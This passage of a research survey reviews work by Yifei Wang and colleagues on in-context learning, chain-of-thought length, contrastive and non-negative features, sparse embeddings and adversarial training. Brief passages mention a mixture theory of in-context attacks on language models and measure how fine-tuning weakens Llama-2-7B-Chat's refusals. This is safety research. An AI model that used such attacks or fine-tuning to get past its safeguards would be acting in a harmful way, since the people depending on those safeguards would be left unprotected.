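In the artificial tests, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same kind of problem that they later gave it, so these tests don't show whether a prompt can teach a model something really new. But context can change what a model attends to. *In-Context Symmetries* (Gupta, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents an image model that uses examples to decide whether to track or ignore rotation or color, with no change to its weights.

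In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Qixun Wang, Yifei Wang and colleagues (2024) found a limit to in-context learning. They trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then gave each model examples from a type of function it had not seen. With enough examples, the model trained on linear functions performed about as well as the best straight-line fit to the new data. It was using the examples to choose among functions it already knew.

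Llama-3-8B had similar trouble. The team invented a rule that gave each word one of ten labels, based on a random calculation on the numbers the model uses to represent that word. Llama's accuracy stayed near 10%, which is chance level. It did much better when the same word appeared earlier in the prompt and it could copy the label. A GPT-2 trained on the task could solve it, so the task is possible for a transformer.

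Their theorem describes how the choice is made in a simplified case where the model has learned a mixture of linear tasks. For two of these tasks, α and β, the prompt changes the ratio of their weights in the prediction to

(weight of α / weight of β) × exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w).

Under mild assumptions, Ψ_w is zero or positive when α fits the examples at least as well as β does. In a long prompt, the same holds for Ψ_μ when the inputs resemble α's training inputs at least as much as β's. The mixture theory of in-context attack has the same basic form, with a harmful and a safe distribution in place of α and β.

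Later work shows that the limit depends on the training data. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions with ten coefficients, each corresponding to a direction in ten-dimensional space. The training functions included only directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well only on directions within the training range. With a larger angle, they did well on all directions, including the opposite of the fixed one.

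This is real generalization, but it took broad training, since directions within 120 degrees make up about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. The new tasks were also still linear functions, so the result does not contradict the finding about unfamiliar function families. However, Goddard and colleagues saw similar transitions in nonlinear problems.

### Longer reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Like extra rounds of self-correction, extra steps give the model more chances both to fix mistakes and to make them. *When More is Less* (Yuyang Wu, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy first rises and then falls as the chain gets longer.

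They tested Qwen2.5 models on hard competition mathematics, with 30 questions for each model and 60 solutions of varying length for each question. The best length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, the longest solutions were up to 40 percentage points less accurate than those of the best length. Harder questions needed longer solutions.

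Real solutions differ in more than length, so the team also trained small GPT-2 models to add numbers. A model can work out 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 in six steps of one addition each or two steps of three. On problems with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps and 68% with 24. When the team rewarded the model for correct answers, it gradually settled on 5 steps.

Their explanation is that shorter steps are easier, but errors accumulate over more steps. If each step is right 98% of the time, a chain of 5 steps is right 90% of the time and a chain of 24 only 62%. A stronger model can do more in each step, so it needs fewer steps.

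Other researchers have confirmed much of this. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also reports that the best chain length increases with difficulty and decreases with a model's ability in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), choosing the shortest of several chains for the same mathematics question, rather than a random one, raised accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average. This does not prove that cutting a chain short would help, since a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the question.

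Two studies from 2026 narrow the claim. *To Think or Not to Think* found that reasoning length mattered mainly for questions a model could solve some of the time, and made little difference to very easy or very hard ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy on single answers in mathematics and programming also rose and then fell with length, but the accuracy of the most common of many answers kept improving. Long reasoning may therefore still help a developer who can run a model many times and use the most common answer.

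Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is a poor guide to how well it understands long documents. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) credits Fang, Yifei Wang and colleagues with a version that measures this better by counting only the words that depend on distant context.

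## Learned features and resistance to errors

In-context defense and self-correction both draw on what a model has already learned. Much of Yifei Wang's other research is about how models learn without labels, and how well what they learn holds up when labels are wrong, images are noisy or an attacker alters the input.

### How matching copies can group a whole class

In contrastive learning, a model learns to match altered copies of the same image, without labels showing that two photographs are both of cars. After training, the features of car images still usually end up close together and far from those of pens, for example. *Chaos is a Ladder* (Yifei Wang, Qi Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explained this by "augmentation overlap", in which strong alterations can make different images of one class look almost the same. Two different cars, for instance, look much alike when cropped to a wheel.

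Suppose photograph A shows the wheel and door of one car, B shows the wheel and headlight of another, and C shows the headlight and number plate of a third. The model learns to give all crops of the same photograph the same representation. The wheel crops from A and B look identical, so they also get the same representation, and A and B must match. The headlight crops make B and C match in the same way. A and C therefore match too, although they have no part in common.

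The general argument uses a graph in which each image is a point. Two images have a link if some alteration of one is identical to some alteration of the other. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Alterations do not change an image's class.
- Within each class, a chain of links connects every pair of images.
- Training succeeds in giving copies of one image the same representation.

All images of a class then share a representation, while training pushes the classes apart. Earlier proofs assumed that two copies of one image are no more alike than copies of two different images in the same class, which is rarely true of two crops from one photograph. Jeff HaoChen and colleagues also analysed this kind of graph in 2021, but for a training loss they designed themselves, whereas Wang's results apply to the standard loss.

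Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and Yisen Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, relaxed two of the assumptions. Let α be the probability that two matched copies differ in class, and ε the largest distance between the representations of matched copies. D measures how long the chains within a class have to be, and M is the number of other images with which the model compares each one. With both losses on the same scale,

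classification loss ≤ contrastive loss + 2Dε + 4√α + e/√M,

where e is about 2.718. There is a similar lower bound. The term 2Dε is there because small mismatches add up along a chain. If D = 4 and ε = 0.05, it comes to 0.4. If one matched pair in a hundred differs in class, 4√α is also 0.4. Both losses must lie between −2 and 2, so these are wide margins. The bound is more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting a model's accuracy.

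The argument fails when alterations are too weak or too strong. If they are too weak for copies of different images to overlap, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by matching copies of each image perfectly and spreading the images out evenly, yet a classifier using its representations may do no better than guessing. If they are so strong that copies overlap too much, links form between images of different classes.

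Zhang and colleagues saw both failures on CIFAR-10. Crops that kept at least 99% of the picture left most images without links, and accuracy was 25%. Crops that kept between 8% and 100% gave 75% accuracy, and 96.4% of the links joined images of the same class. Crops that kept only 1% to 3% gave 29% accuracy, and 87.6% of the links joined images of different classes. The team could not compare every possible crop, so it linked images whose crops had similar representations in a trained model. The link counts therefore depend partly on the kind of learning they are meant to explain.

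Wang and colleagues also use the theory to choose alterations without labels. They measure the share of altered copies whose nearest neighbour comes from a different image. This share should be high before training, because copies of different images overlap, and low afterwards, because the model has separated them. The score is one minus the final share, divided by one minus the initial share, so a fall from 60% to 10% gives 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. On several image collections, the score rose and fell with accuracy as the alterations became stronger.

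The group also connected contrastive learning to graph neural networks, in which points pass messages to their neighbours, much as matching spreads along a chain of crops. Its work on masked autoencoders deals with a similar choice, in which the developer decides what to hide instead of how to crop.

### Features that people can read

Augmentation overlap explains which images end up with similar representations, but the individual numbers in a representation, called features, may still mean nothing to a person. Contrastive losses usually depend only on the inner product of two representations, found by multiplying their features pair by pair and adding the results. Rotating all the representations together changes the features but leaves every inner product the same.

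Suppose a model represents cats as (1, 0) and planes as (0, 1), so the first feature means "cat" and the second means "plane". After a rotation of 45 degrees, cats are at (0.71, 0.71) and planes at (−0.71, 0.71). The inner product of two cats is still 1, and that of a cat and a plane is still 0, so the loss is the same. But the second feature now has the same value for cats and planes, and neither feature stands for one kind of object.

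In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024), Yifei Wang, Qi Zhang and colleagues removed most of this freedom by replacing negative feature values with zero. This rules out the rotated planes above, so the only change still allowed in the example is swapping the two features. It also makes the features sparse, meaning mostly zero. Training pushes the inner product of two unrelated images' features toward zero. Without negative values, the terms of that product cannot cancel out, so the two images must have few active features in common.

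Under ideal conditions, each feature is proportional to the probability that an image belongs to one hidden category, such as a particular type of car. The solution is then unique, apart from the order and scale of the features. The proof requires every category to have at least one image that belongs to it alone. It also assumes that matched copies are independent draws from one category, which is close to the assumption that *Chaos is a Ladder* rejected as unrealistic. Wang and colleagues argue that this assumption is more plausible for narrow categories than for broad classes.

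About 90% of the features were zero for any given image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. The team also measured disentanglement, the degree to which each feature carries information that the others do not. On ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, the score rose from 0.79 to 5.93 for the top ten features but only from 0.47 to 0.48 on average across all features, so the benefit was concentrated in the most informative features.

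A simple classifier trained on the features was slightly more accurate on ImageNet-100 than one trained on ordinary features, at 69.4% compared with 68.7%. Accuracy also rose slightly on unfamiliar versions of the pictures, from 19.6% to 21.2% for images with altered textures and from 27.1% to 28.0% for sketches.

Sparse features are also easier to discard. Keeping the 512 most active of 2,048 features left classification accuracy unchanged at 68.9%, while keeping a random 512 reduced it to 64.3%. These features came from the projection head, a small network that developers normally remove after training, so the result may not apply to the representations they usually keep.

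The group had also tried to make features unique with tri-factor contrastive learning, which learns how important each feature is. Zhang and Wang later wrote that such methods can hardly scale to large datasets and still perform competitively.

### Monosemantic features under noise

A monosemantic feature responds to a single recognizable concept, while a polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated ones. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2024), Qi Zhang, Yifei Wang and colleagues tested whether monosemantic features make a model more robust, meaning less prone to errors when its data are poor.

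They trained image models without labels and compared features from ordinary contrastive learning, from its non-negative version, and from a sparse autoencoder added to the ordinary model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that reconstructs the model's representation from only a few active features. They then froze the features and trained a simple classifier on them, after randomly replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

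| Dataset and features | No wrong labels | 50% wrong | 90% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ordinary | 66.8% | 56.4% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet-100, sparse autoencoder | 66.2% | 59.7% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet-100, non-negative | 66.7% | 62.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 54.5% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100, sparse autoencoder | 54.4% | 51.3% | 39.1% |
| CIFAR-100, non-negative | 52.8% | 52.3% | 44.9% |

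A classifier can learn from labels that are 90% wrong because the errors are spread over 99 other classes, which leaves the correct label about 11 times as common as any single wrong one. Real labelling errors are seldom spread so evenly, since people tend to confuse particular pairs of classes, and uneven errors may be harder to withstand.

Both kinds of monosemantic features also did better when the team added random noise to the test images, and the advantage grew with the noise. When the team retrained the whole model on only 10% of the labelled images, a non-negative version of the training loss raised accuracy by 3.9 points. It lowered accuracy on the training images, which suggests the model was memorizing less.

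There is less evidence on language models. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Zhang and colleagues adapted LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Their version, MonoLoRA, replaces negative values inside the additions with zero. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two tasks and used another model, ShieldGemma, to rate its answers to questions from a safety dataset. Lower ratings mean safer answers, and the original model scored 4.83.

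After training on SST-2, a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, the rating was 7.90 with LoRA and 3.53 with MonoLoRA. After training on Dolly, a set of general instructions, the ratings were nearly the same, at 6.12 with LoRA and 6.04 with MonoLoRA. With a second rating model, the improvements were small on both tasks, so most of the apparent safety gain comes from one task and one rating model. The team also found that between 37% and 46% of the values inside the additions were zero, but this does not show that each remaining value stood for a single concept.

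None of these experiments includes a jailbreak or an image altered on purpose to cause an error. Random noise is a much weaker test because an attacker looks for the worst possible change.

### What sparse features cost

Zhang and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the common belief that readable features reduce accuracy, but on clean data their non-negative features were slightly less accurate, by 0.1 points on ImageNet-100 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100. The earlier paper reported gains of 0.7 and 1.1 points on the same datasets, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the set-up.

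In their theory, monosemantic features also have a drawback. The theory considers two concepts, x₁ and x₂, and a model that must use a single feature to tell which is larger. The monosemantic feature is x₁ and the polysemantic one is x₁ − x₂. On clean data, the polysemantic feature separates the two classes better, scoring 10.2 against 6.2. When between 25% and 50% of the labels are wrong, the monosemantic feature scores higher.

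However, the score does not measure accuracy. Since x₁ − x₂ is positive exactly when x₁ is larger, a classifier with a cut-off at zero is always right. It could learn that cut-off from enough data as long as most labels were correct. The theory is therefore more relevant to small samples and simple classifiers than to learning from noisy labels in general.

In *Beyond Matryoshka* (2025), Tiansheng Wen, Yifei Wang and colleagues used sparse features to compress the embeddings that search systems store. Their method maps a finished embedding to a much longer vector and keeps only the largest few values, typically 32. It learns by reconstructing the original embedding and through a form of non-negative contrastive learning. Training on ImageNet took about half an hour on one GPU.

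The main alternative, Matryoshka representation learning, trains the whole model so that the first few numbers of an embedding can also be used alone. Wen and colleagues report that their method outperforms it by 9% on image classification and 15% on text retrieval for the same computing budget.

In the follow-up work on embeddings with only two or four active numbers, Guo and colleagues measured what is lost at each step. The figures below are averages over six kinds of text task, all using one embedding model.

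| Active numbers | Average score | Text retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (original) | 69.99 | 49.35 |
| 64 | 68.08 | 47.92 |
| 16 | 65.76 | 43.38 |
| 4 | 61.01 | 39.04 |
| 2 | 58.38 | 37.48 |

Using 64 active numbers instead of 4,096 lowers the score by about two points, which many developers would accept for a search about 20 times as fast. Using only two lowers it by nearly 12 points and makes the search about 300 times as fast. The method still fails with a single active number.

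Labels helped a great deal at this extreme. With two active positions, the earlier method scored 44.2. Gradually reducing the number of active positions during training raised the score only to 45.3, adding labelled pairs raised it to 49.1, and doing both raised it to 53.3.

All these figures come from Wang and his co-authors, and they measure sparsity, which is related to readability but not the same. Outside the group, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) have tried to improve readable features directly. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, they train nested sparse autoencoders, so that the first group of features has to rebuild the input without the rest. This is another way to limit what a small set of features loses.

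### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training deals with the deliberate alterations that the tests of monosemantic features left out. It is a contest between two programs. For each training image x̄ with label y, an attacker looks for an altered version x that gives the model the highest loss, and a trainer then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss:

min over θ of the average of [max over x of loss(f_θ(x), y)], with x within a distance ε of x̄.

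In the usual test on small images, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard for a person to notice. In the 2021 workshop paper that linked robustness to image generation, and in a related ICLR 2022 paper, Wang described training against such an attacker as a way of training an energy-based model, which gives lower scores to more likely inputs.

Ordinary training usually benefits from running longer, but adversarial training often suffers from robust overfitting, in which the model gets better at resisting attacks on its training images and worse at resisting attacks on new ones. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Yifei Wang, Liangchen Li and colleagues (2023) traced this to the standard practice of reducing the learning rate partway through training. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Robust overfitting did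 not occur when the team left the rate alone, but it began immediately when they reduced it, no matter when they did so.

Their explanation is that smaller updates let the trainer fit finer detail, which upsets its balance with the attacker. Suppose the attacker adds a faint pattern typical of dogs to a photograph of a cat, and the model classifies it as a dog. Before the updates shrink, the trainer cannot fix many such errors. Afterwards it can, but it does so by making the model memorize that this faint dog pattern means "cat". This association is false in general, so an attacker can now make the model label a new photograph of a dog as a cat by strengthening a pattern that dogs already have.

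If this account is right, a model that often mistook cats for dogs in training should more often mistake dogs for cats in testing after the learning rate is reduced. Wang and colleagues found this pattern, and it was almost absent when they kept the learning rate constant. These paired errors are the best evidence for the account, because a general tendency to memorize would not explain them as easily. They also found that overfitting was worst with attacks of medium strength, at about 10 steps out of 255. Weak attacks add few misleading patterns, and very strong ones add patterns that the trainer cannot memorize.

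The remedy, ReBAT, weakens the trainer. It reduces the learning rate less sharply and penalizes the model when its predictions differ from those of a copy that uses a running average of its past weights. A second version, ReBAT++, also strengthens the attacker after the learning rate is reduced. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks. AWP is an earlier remedy.

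| Training method | Robust accuracy at best point | Robust accuracy at end | Ordinary accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.5% | 42.3% | 84.7% |
| Weight averaging alone | 49.9% | 43.8% | 84.9% |
| AWP | 50.1% | 49.9% | 80.6% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% | 81.9% |
| ReBAT++ | 51.5% | 51.4% | 78.9% |

ReBAT almost eliminated the decline, though AWP had already come close, and ReBAT finished training 1.4 points ahead of AWP. On CIFAR-100, standard training fell from 24.8% to 19.8%, while ReBAT went from 27.6% to 27.3%. The team chose the best point with a different attack, so ReBAT's final figure can be slightly higher than the figure at its best point.

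Even so, the ReBAT model misclassified almost half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images. Strengthening the attacker as well raised final robustness by only 0.2 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3 points.
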